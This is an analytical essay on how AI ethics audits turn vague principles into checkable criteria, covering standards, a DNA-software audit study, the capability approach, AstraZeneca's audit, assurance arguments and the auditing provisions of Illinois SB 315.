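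| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published July 2025 | What certifiers need in order to audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | The same |
| IEEE 7000 | Published 2021 | How to collect stakeholders' values and turn them into design requirements | Which values win, and how much is enough |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 edition | Levels of transparency for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators | Which level a particular system needs |
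| Harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act | First draft opened for public comment in October 2025 | Intended to give technical detail for the Act's duties on high-risk systems | Depends on the final texts |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own objectives for AI. A lender could set the objective of sending every refused applicant a feature attribution chart, pursue it diligently and get a certificate. The certificate would be good evidence that the lender manages its AI systematically, but it wouldn't show that applicants understand the charts. ISO/IEC 42006 should make certifiers more consistent with one another, but it doesn't define explainability.

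IEEE's standards go further in some respects. Under IEEE 7001, different people need different explanations, so a company and an auditor who use it must at least specify whom an explanation is for. IEEE 7000 starts with the people a system affects. Spiekermann, who helped develop that standard, argues that lists of principles are not enough to base ethical design on.

The EU's harmonised standards matter most legally. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the legal duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for these standards. The first draft to reach public comment concerns quality management, so it resembles ISO/IEC 42001 more than a test of any particular system. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason when it proposed postponing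 the rules for high-risk systems.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that extend beyond a single AI model to the system around it. The review excluded ISO and IEEE standards as inaccessible or underdeveloped, but its literature search dates from November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed or discussed an audit method without applying an existing one. The review also found that the AI Act gives little guidance on who should carry out its audits or what qualities those audits should evaluate.

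ISO charges for its standards, which is a problem because the IAASB wants a report's intended users to be able to see the criteria. IEEE offers several of its AI ethics standards for free. In a 2024 ruling in a toy safety case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

### Five DNA audits and a permissive standard

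A published standard can still be so loose that almost anything can pass. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, a 2020 American standard for testing software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. The software compares a sample, which often contains DNA from several people, with a suspect's profile. It produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably.

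A laboratory must run its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. Judges rely on the tests, and two federal courts have excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Another treated a program's compliance with standards, including those of the body that published ASB 018, as a reason to admit its results.

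Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a public repository, all on a program called STRmix. They took every "shall" requirement for laboratories in ASB 018 and read any ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. On those readings, all five audits complied. The table gives some examples.

| Wording in the standard | Permissive reading | What happened in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" precision | Some part of the report deals with it | Palm Beach relied on its tests of an earlier version and on other experiments |
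| "Consider the effect" of miscounting contributors | The report considers any effect on the software's behaviour | Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number when they measured error rates |
| Perform "sufficient studies" | Some test uses at least two samples | Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, New York on eight samples |
| Show potential "limitations", a word the standard doesn't define | The report claims that its samples suit the intended use | None of the laboratories ruled out any type of DNA sample |

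These gaps could affect a trial. In New York's 2021 audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's false negatives occurred in such cases. An audit that supplies the true number will miss these errors. In Maryland's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what rates would be acceptable.

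The study shows what the standard permits, but not what it caused. Three of the five audits predate ASB 018, and only Maryland's is described as complying with it. An official assessor might read "sufficient" more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses on this kind of evidence, and five reports are a small share of the roughly one hundred that should exist. But if the older audits already complied with the standard, it gave those laboratories no reason to change anything.

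The permissive readings are also very easy to check, because two auditors would nearly always agree on whether a report discusses precision at all. Such a requirement is reliable but has little relevance.

Jin and colleagues recommend that the people who write standards describe the outcome they want from each stage of an audit and then work out the least a laboratory could do to comply. The standard should name who does each task, the minimum they must do and the steps in between. For example, a laboratory can't show that its samples represent its casework until it has written down what casework it intends to do. Jin and colleagues also want standards bodies to involve people other than the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, who have good reason to resist the flexibility that laboratories want.

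They would let each laboratory set its own limit on the error rate, as long as its results could show that the software had failed. Following their advice, one might replace "address sensitivity" with: "Before testing, the laboratory shall state the highest false negative rate it will accept. Its own analysts shall then estimate the number of contributors in at least 50 samples of each type it plans to analyse. It shall not use the software on any type that exceeds the stated rate." A laboratory that stated 5% and found 16% for five-person samples would have to stop using the software on them. But it could also have stated 20%, so somebody else still has to judge whether the limit is reasonable, as with the definitions that platforms write for themselves.

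### When the indicator misses the value

The most common complaint about checkable criteria is that auditors end up measuring something other than the principle. This can happen even with an indicator that was initially good. Suppose the insurer removes the button for requesting a day off, so that users have to type the request. Only the most determined users then make one, and they ignore the coach's messages anyway. The measured drop shrinks to 1 point and the coach passes, although it steers everyone else as much as before.

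The AI Ethics Impact Group offers a partial answer. It treats indicators as necessary conditions for meeting a criterion, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. If that is right, failing one indicator means the system doesn't meet the criterion, but passing them all means only that the auditor found no violation. She should then report that she "found no steering among users who asked for a day off", rather than that the coach respects autonomy. She can also make the indicator harder to game by tracking how many users ask for a day off, since a sudden fall would reveal the insurer's trick.

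Auditors may also neglect principles that are hard to measure. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who audit AI, from 23 organisations in seven countries, for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They found that audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, to the exclusion of other principles. Auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance teams and seldom spoke to the public. Even bias had no standard tests, so auditors had to make vague requirements workable themselves. One had planned to define fairness and then measure it, but "abandoned this idea" after reading more about the subject.

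The AI Ethics Impact Group's label is also biased towards what can be measured. The group chose its six values partly for "operability", and autonomy is not among them.

I don't think this defeats the remedy, because the health coach experiment shows that at least part of autonomy is measurable, though measuring it is slower and more expensive than calculating an impact ratio. Schiff and colleagues attribute the narrow focus largely to regulation, which determined what clients wanted audited, so different rules could widen it. They conducted their interviews between April and August 2022, before the AI Act became law, and the pattern may have changed since. In the meantime, an auditor can list the principles she did not assess, so that readers don't assume a system that passed a bias test also met the other principles.

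The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. A 5-point limit on steering sets how much manipulation people have to put up with, and an unelected committee would write it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that companies may capture standards bodies and shape the rules in their own favour. A fair procedure helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good standard. The body that wrote ASB 018 follows national rules on openness, balance and consensus. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that criteria from a recognised body with a transparent procedure are suitable, provided they are relevant to the report's users. ASB 018 would have a strong claim to that presumption, even though it uses vague verbs such as "address" and "consider".

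Refusing to set a limit leaves the moral choice to the company or the auditor, who have no better mandate to make it. Dividing the work is more promising. Elected bodies, or agencies that answer to them, could decide how much steering or how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, and technical committees could decide how to measure them. New York did part of this when its council chose disparate impact and a city agency wrote the formula, so New Yorkers know which officials are responsible for the law's gaps.

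## Assessing what people are able to do instead of principles

A numerical limit makes a principle easier to check, but somebody still has to decide what the principle means. Ratti and Graves propose that auditors ask how a system affects people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do or be, instead of looking for principles. On this view, an AI tool is ethically questionable if it takes away capabilities that people need for a dignified life.

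The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began developing the capability approach in the 1970s. He distinguishes functionings, which are what a person does or is, from capabilities, which are what a person is able to do or be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have the same functioning, because neither is eating, but only the person fasting has the capability to eat. A capability is also more than a legal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but not the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

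The conditions that let a person turn a resource into a capability are called conversion factors. For a bicycle, they include:

- personal factors, such as knowing how to ride
- social factors, such as whether custom allows women to cycle
- environmental factors, such as decent roads.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express this as a formula:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the resources a person has, s the conditions of her society, c her own characteristics, f the way she uses the resources, and b the resulting functionings. Her freedom is the set of every b she could reach by choosing a different x or f. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same b but very different sets.

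The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks that governments must secure a minimum level of each for everyone, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another.

Ratti and Graves derive two questions for an audit:

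1. Which conversion factors must users have to benefit from the system?
2. How do the system's data and design take account of those factors?

The first question calls for philosophy and sociology, and the second for a technical investigation.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Ratti and Graves apply their questions to an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the extra-help programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

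The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But for a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so they had to be sicker to get the same score.

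The algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its scores with costs but failed one that compared them with illness. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile of scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

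| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting costs. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as White patients by 84%.

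Ratti and Graves think the developers assumed that everyone had similar access to health care. Spending reflects illness only among people who can get treatment, and access depends on conversion factors such as insurance, income and living near a clinic. An auditor who asked what sick people need in order to get treatment would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

But the auditor could also have stopped too early. Every patient in the study had insurance, so she would have passed the algorithm if she thought insurance was the decisive factor. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The audit question is useful, but answering it requires knowing a lot about patients' lives. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with medical records, without using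 the capability approach.

### Meals for diabetes patients

Ratti and Graves use an invented company to show how an audit could work. The company delivers nutritious meals to people with diabetes, and an AI tool searches electronic health records for the patients who would benefit most. The auditors look at each stage of the tool's development for places where the developers dealt with conversion factors or made assumptions about them.

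When the company defines the problem, it has to decide what the meals should achieve. Lower blood sugar is an obvious aim, but adults choose what they eat, so Ratti and Graves also want the developers to consider patients' motivation and circumstances. A patient with no transport to a shop that sells healthy food would be a good candidate for the meals, but a homeless patient might have nowhere to store or heat them.

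The choice of data raises similar issues. Some records export cleanly, while others are scanned documents full of gaps and errors, so developers have a practical reason to leave out the scans. But if the scans come mainly from poorly served areas, leaving them out means the tool will learn little about patients who live far from shops and clinics.

Missing values can also have several explanations. A patient may have no recent blood test because she can't get to the clinic, because she ignores medical advice, or because she monitors herself at home and doesn't report the results. Suppose the tool selects patients for meals if their long-term blood sugar is at least 8%, and fills each gap with the average recorded value of 7.4%. It will then reject everyone without a recent test. This does no harm to a patient who monitors herself at home and has a true value of 6.5%, but a patient who can't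 reach the clinic and has a true value of 9.5% will miss out on meals she badly needs.

Developers may again lose information about access when they combine many variables into a few to simplify the model. They then have to decide how to judge whether the model works. Ratti and Graves want the company to compare the meals with alternatives such as nutritional advice, and to consider the consequences of missing patients who would have benefited. If the company measures success with blood tests that patients do at home, it also assumes that they know how to monitor themselves.

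### Documents, software and a workshop

The audit has four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, including standard documents about its data and model.
2. Software searches this account for passages that involve conversion factors. An internal auditor chooses the search terms with help from other experts.
3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists, social scientists or both, compare these passages with what they have learned about the conditions patients need. They may also use fairness measures to see which groups the tool leaves out.
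4. The auditors and developers discuss the results, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design.

This procedure could catch the blood test problem, because the developers would have to describe how they fill gaps in the data. It is less likely to catch problems nobody thought about. If the developers never considered whether patients have freezers, their account won't mention freezers and the software will have nothing to flag. The auditors could reduce this risk by first making their own list of conversion factors, then asking about any that the account doesn't mention.

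The software only directs people to relevant passages. London and Heidari say they do not intend anyone to use their formal model to automate compliance, and they expect ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries.

### One vague framework for another

Ratti and Graves acknowledge the worry that they have replaced one framework with another "suffering from the same flaws", since "expand people's health capability" sounds as vague as "respect autonomy". They reply that auditors can break a capability down into conversion factors and investigate how the system handles each one.

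This gives an auditor something to point to in a system. She can find the rule that replaces a missing blood test result with 7.4%, whereas she will not find autonomy in the code. She can also check facts about patients, such as how many have a freezer, and a company and an external auditor should be able to agree on these facts. The earlier experiment with refusal letters already resembled a capability test, because the auditor measured whether people could find a mistake in their files rather than whether the letter contained an explanation.

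Assessing capabilities is a weaker answer to the specification problem, because the company and the auditor still have to agree on what the capability is. Ratti and Graves discuss several accounts of health capability. Nussbaum's definition includes being able to have good health and to be adequately nourished, but Ratti and Graves think it focuses too much on results and not enough on freedom. They draw instead on Jennifer Prah Ruger, who distinguishes how healthy a person is (health functioning) from the person's ability to pursue the health goals they value (health agency). Ratti and Graves define health capability as the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in health matters.

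Suppose the company delivers a fixed menu to 1,000 patients for six months. Blood sugar reaches a healthy level in 700 of them. But patients can't choose their meals, and when the deliveries stop, only 150 can put together a suitable meal themselves.

| Reading of health capability | Criterion | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to have good health and be adequately nourished | Most patients reach a healthy blood sugar level | 700 of 1,000 do | Pass |
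| Having the opportunity to take responsibility for one's health | Most patients can choose and prepare suitable meals | 150 of 1,000 can | Fail |

The company and the auditor agree on every figure but reach opposite verdicts, for the same reason as before. London and Heidari would also require help to do more than remove a deficit, because they think it can still be unjustified paternalism if it doesn't advance the person's own plans. Meals that a patient never wanted might fail that test even if her blood sugar improved.

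Even if they agreed on a definition, they would still have to decide how much capability is enough. Nussbaum requires a minimum level of each central capability, but Ratti and Graves acknowledge that the level is unclear. They suggest that a minimum such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone could make the company's trade-offs easier. It would, but neither the capability approach nor the facts about freezers justify setting the minimum at one meal rather than two.

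Even the list of capabilities is open to dispute. Sen refuses to endorse a single fixed list made by theorists without public discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one researcher has counted at least 14 methods of selecting capabilities, and it describes the approach as "underspecified". This openness allows for different theories and local circumstances, which is useful in philosophy but unhelpful to an auditor who needs one baseline. Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs adds another difficulty, because a gain in one capability cannot make up for a loss in another. Ratti and Graves look only at health to keep their example simple, but an auditor who used the whole list would also have to ask, for instance, whether home deliveries left patients more isolated.

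People can read "conversion factor" differently too. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which simulates homelessness policy, treats social conversion factors as social and legal norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes discriminatory practices and power relations. An auditor who looked only for norms could miss a doctor who takes Black patients' pain less seriously, because no law or custom tells the doctor to do so.

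Capabilities are also harder to measure than functionings. If a patient throws away a meal, an auditor can count it as uneaten, but she also needs to know whether the patient could have eaten it. She might visit 100 patients who left meals uneaten and find that 60 had no way to heat them and 40 preferred their own cooking. The programme failed to expand a capability for the first group, while the second may have been exercising one. Evidence can show which group a patient belongs to, although collecting it takes time and money.

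### Inside the company

The four-step audit is for a company's own staff, which limits its ability to settle a dispute with an external auditor. Ratti and Graves chose internal audits because they are better suited to making developers think about ethics while they can still change the design. A workshop can improve the tool without reaching a verdict. Even if the company's ethicists and developers agree that the fixed menu expands health capability, an external auditor may read "health capability" differently. She would then have no more reason to accept their conclusion than she had to accept the company's reading of autonomy.

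Internal auditors also depend on the company for their jobs, and patients take part in the audit only if someone invites them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Her objection is to Nussbaum's theory, but it also has some force against an audit in which company staff decide what patients need.

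An external auditor could still use the two questions. She could answer the first by interviewing patients, without seeing the company's code. To answer the second, she would need the developers' account of their design, which companies often withhold. With both answers, she could show the company where its assumptions differed from patients' lives. She and the company would still need to agree on which capability mattered and how much of it was enough.

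Ratti and Graves still accept that principles have a role in law, but recommend capabilities for the everyday choices that developers make beyond what the law requires. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) gives capabilities a broader purpose, because people can use them to judge a system's goals without examining its technical design. External auditors are often in this position, so the approach could be useful to them even if the four steps are not.

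### Little use in audits so far

No company seems to have published an audit that follows the four steps. Ratti led a one-year research project on capability-based auditing of medical AI in 2023, according to the University of Bristol's page *Dr Emanuele Ratti*, but the article's main example of an audit is the fictional meal company.

The closest practical use is *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI advice. It contains 400 messages from imaginary people whose circumstances stop them from using rights or resources they have on paper. The messages hint at the obstacle without naming it. In one, a PhD student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that tells her to apply for an emergency visa has given her advice she may be unable to use.

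An AI judge scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for recommending something she could do, and the second score was 24% lower on average. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for feasible advice. No model averaged more than 3.08 for avoiding physical and social harm, so even advice that people could follow was often risky.

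On a sample of replies, the AI judge agreed with people from the regions concerned at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. That is high compared with most of the agreement measured on broad principles, and suggests that judges can be fairly consistent when asked what someone is able to do. But the researchers had made the cases clearer than many real ones by removing messages when the people checking them disagreed or were unsure. They also required the judge to list the constraints it found before scoring a reply. An auditor of the meal programme would have to discover the patients' constraints herself, and the benchmark sets no minimum score for passing.

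## Agreeing on the meaning before the evidence is gathered

A company and an auditor can agree on one reading of a principle or capability for a particular audit, or on how someone will choose it, before anyone knows which readings the system satisfies. They can do this even if they never agree on which of several defensible readings is best.

Agreeing on a reading before seeing the results makes a large difference. Suppose a principle has five defensible readings, and a mediocre system has a 40% chance of passing under each. If the parties fix one reading in advance, the system passes 40% of the time. If the company picks the reading after seeing all the results, the system fails only when it fails under all five, so it passes 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time. If a hostile auditor picks afterwards, the system must pass under all five, which happens 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% of the time. These figures assume that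 the five results are independent. Real results would overlap, which narrows the gap, but whoever chooses after seeing them still has a considerable advantage.

### AstraZeneca's audit

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent its ethics-based audit. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published five principles in November 2020, and a professional services firm carried out the audit in late 2021.

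AstraZeneca tried to settle beforehand what its principles meant by writing a compliance document that broke each one into more concrete statements. Some of these described things an auditor could look for, such as documentation of algorithms. Others mostly repeated the principle. Under "fair", for example, the company promised to "treat people and communities fairly and equitably". It then let each business area develop its own way of governing AI, as long as it fitted the published principles.

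The audit showed that the business areas understood "risk" differently. Many people in research and development work with patients or their data, and they thought of risks to patients. People in the commercial division thought of financial and contractual risks. The difference mattered because AstraZeneca used each system's risk to decide how closely to govern it. If a supplier's tool might leak patients' records but the contract made the supplier pay for any leak, research and development could reasonably call the risk high while the commercial division called it low.

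Staff also disagreed about what counted as AI. "We are not doing any AI projects," said one manager, whose team did large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add red tape to well-established systems. AstraZeneca resolved this with examples instead of a definition, which is a practical way to deal with a vague term in advance. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. However, the company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the external auditors relied on the business areas to select projects for them to examine.

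The auditors interviewed managers and developers and read samples of documentation. Some employees were surprised that they did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs. The auditors asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when auditors and staff debated how to measure qualities like fairness. They concluded that metrics are mainly useful for prompting ethical deliberation, not for deciding whether a system is ethical.

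This approach is sensible for an audit meant to help the company's own managers. But the participants were still discussing what would count as evidence of fairness during the audit, and they tested no systems, so the audit could not establish that any system was fair.

Much of the difficulty was organisational. AstraZeneca spent over six months writing the principles and another year introducing them, yet some employees had still not heard of the compliance document by the time of the audit. When a system came from an outside supplier, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how its developers had collected their data. Mökander and Floridi recommend one company-wide standard for checking compliance and local versions for open-ended questions about risk. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. The study did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

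### A reading the company can defend in public

In their 2021 commentary on ethics-based auditing, Mökander and Floridi write that one function of an audit is to reach resolutions that, "even when imperfect, are at least publicly defensible". They don't give a test for this, but a company could reasonably start by publishing its reading of a principle, with reasons that people who prefer another reading could take seriously.

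The insurer with the health coach would struggle to defend recorded consent publicly. But the health service with the emergency advice app could defend "no worse than the nurses", and its auditor could defend her stricter limit. Companies and auditors can therefore use public defence to rule out poor readings, but not to choose between good ones.

It also requires a public audience. AstraZeneca published its principles, but the audit was for internal decision-makers, and a confidentiality agreement kept even the auditor's name secret.

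### Assurance arguments

Safety engineers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This format makes disputed readings easier to find. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted it after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion. Porter, Habli and colleagues adapt the method to ethics in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

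The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into sub-claims, explains why they support it, and cites evidence for each. Key terms get their own labelled definitions. Porter and colleagues define a system as ethically acceptable, for instance, if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. For autonomy, they use five sub-claims:

- The system does not unduly nudge or coerce people.
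- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to features of the situation that they would want it to respond to.
- They can give informed consent or opt out.
- They can physically stop it or intervene.

The list covers consent, control and freedom from steering, and each sub-claim needs its own evidence.

The same method could work for explainability. The table sketches an argument for the lender whose model refuses loans, with invented results.

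| Part | Statement | Test and result |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The lender's refusals are explainable | Depends on the sub-claims |
| Definition | "Explainable" means that a refused applicant can find a mistake in her file and get it corrected | None, because this is a choice |
| Sub-claim | The letter gives the real reason | Without the stated reason, the model should approve at least 95% of 500 refusals. It approves 440 (88%) |
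| Sub-claim | Applicants understand the reason | At least 75% of 200 volunteers should find a planted mistake. 164 (82%) do |
| Sub-claim | The lender corrects mistakes | At least 90% of 60 justified complaints should lead to a new decision within a month. 57 (95%) do |

The argument fails because too many letters give the wrong reason. The lender can't reply that 82% of volunteers understood their letters, because that result supports a different sub-claim. If the lender thinks explanations are for engineers, it has to challenge the definition, which it can do before the auditor recruits any volunteers. Everyone can then see that the lender's definition would make the sub-claims about understanding and complaints unnecessary.

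Porter and colleagues also want transparency about the human decisions behind a system, so a fuller version would include who approved the model and who chose the 95% figure.

A clear argument can still rest on a bad definition. The company will often write the argument and could choose the definition after seeing the results, so each definition needs a date showing when it was chosen. Porter and colleagues' example is an imaginary robo-taxi service, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a real dispute.

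Porter and colleagues propose to settle the remaining trade-offs by deliberation. They first exclude any arrangement in which a group, such as pedestrians, bears risks and gets no benefit. Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, then compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal considerations. The participants adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues warn that the parties with "the deepest pockets" must not dominate. They intend their test of reasonable rejection to stop such parties from vetoing every plan that doesn't favour them, but people can disagree about which objections are reasonable.

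### Teams that look for conflicts

Z-Inspection, a method for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, relies more on discussion. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes three phases: a team sets up the assessment, identifies and maps ethical, technical and legal issues, and recommends ways to resolve them. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a team from several disciplines works through scenarios of the system in use, examines claims about it and the evidence for them, and links each issue to an ethical principle.

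The issues include tensions between principles. A team that assessed the health coach might write that tailored messages serve beneficence by getting more people to exercise, but threaten autonomy by making people less likely to take a day off they wanted. A heart specialist might care more about the exercise and a users' representative more about the day off. The insurer and the auditor would then have a written account of the conflict before they chose a criterion.

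Mökander notes that teams have used Z-Inspection in healthcare and environmental monitoring. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a team used the method during the design of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues that the method is better than box-ticking because it exposes tensions. It also reports that the method has improved alignment with ethical principles and increased trust, but the research it cites for those benefits is by Zicari and colleagues, who introduced the method.

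Z-Inspection ends in recommendations, and a team can accurately describe a tension between principles without deciding which one should prevail. The process is therefore better suited to preparing for a pass-or-fail audit than to replacing one.

### Letting auditors choose the metrics

The same problem affects audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that standards for outside assessments were "nascent". Developers typically hired assessors under confidential, one-off contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information.

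Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only validating what the company has chosen. Auditors would compare a developer's practices with its own safety policies, regulations and industry best practices. The developer could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

This gives auditors more freedom than they have in Europe's platform audits, where they base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. It also makes the company less likely to interpret the principles in its own favor. To prevent herself from doing the same, the auditor could file her criteria and methods with a third party before testing. The exact test questions could stay secret so that the developer can't train its model to pass them.

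To stop companies from picking auditors likely to favour them, the paper recommends standard contract terms, accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

An Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

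The framework must deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including incorporating national and international standards and setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't say where those thresholds should be.

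The auditor therefore judges a developer mainly against the developer's own framework. Suppose a model can break into a test network in 10 of 100 attempts. One developer requires extra safeguards at 5 successes, and another at 50. Both could release this model and get a clean audit, though only the first would have to add safeguards. The "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" that the Act refers to govern how the auditor works and don't set a level of safety the model has to meet.

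Commentators have described even this duty differently. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit tests whether the developer complied with its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". The Act's text only partly supports that last description. An auditor has to look at risks and mitigations to check whether the developer did what it promised, but the Act does not require her to judge whether the promises were good enough.

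NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in its *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the audit certifies safety, but an auditor can check a specific promise without an agreed standard of safety. Vague promises are a bigger problem. NYU Stern quotes one from an existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can hardly break. A developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer such wording, because failing to follow its framework can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

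Developers can also change their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a new model exceeded a threshold, its developer could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and comply with the new version. The public would at least know about the change. A rule that applied the old threshold to any model the developer had already tested would give better protection.

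### Who has the last word

The arrangements differ in who chooses the reading and who can overrule that choice.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reading | Who can overrule the choice |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's audit | The company and its business areas | Nobody outside the company |
| Assurance argument | The company, with affected people if it follows Porter and colleagues | A regulator, if the system needs approval |
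| Z-Inspection | A mixed team recommends one | Whoever receives the recommendations |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The auditor, within shared standards | A body that oversees auditors, mainly through its standards |
| SB 315 | The developer | A court, but only to enforce the Act and the framework |

A company knows its system best but benefits from a lenient reading of the principle. An auditor is more detached, but the company can replace her, as X did after an unfavourable report. SB 315 forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but they can still hire a different auditor the following year. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal law under which the government would license and oversee auditors. This could remove the most lenient auditors, but dealing with lenient thresholds would also require the government to set standards for the frameworks.

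Affected people have the strongest claim to be heard, but a company that chooses their representatives can choose people likely to agree with it. Regulators have a public mandate, though companies lobby the legislators who write their rules. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York dropped an audit requirement from its own AI safety law after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Courts are harder to lobby and give public reasons for their decisions, but they have to wait for a lawsuit, and only the Attorney General can sue for SB 315's penalties.

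Dividing the work of interpreting a principle would limit each party's influence. The company could propose a reading, and affected people could object to it. The auditor would accept or reject the reading before testing, much as ISAE 3000 already requires auditors to check that criteria are suitable before they take a job. A regulator or court could settle any remaining disputes.

Such procedures take time. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours over 14 weeks, the equivalent of three or four people working full-time, even though it included no technical tests. That is little for a company of 76,000 people, but it would occupy more than a third of the staff at a ten-person start-up. Large panels of specialists and affected people make most sense for systems that could do serious harm.

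A small company could still write down its reading on one page. The insurer's page might say that autonomy means freedom from steering and that tailored messages may reduce days off by less than 5 percentage points, and explain why the insurer rejected recorded consent. It should also include a few borderline cases with the correct verdicts, because AI judges still disagreed about broad rules when given the same instructions for reading them.

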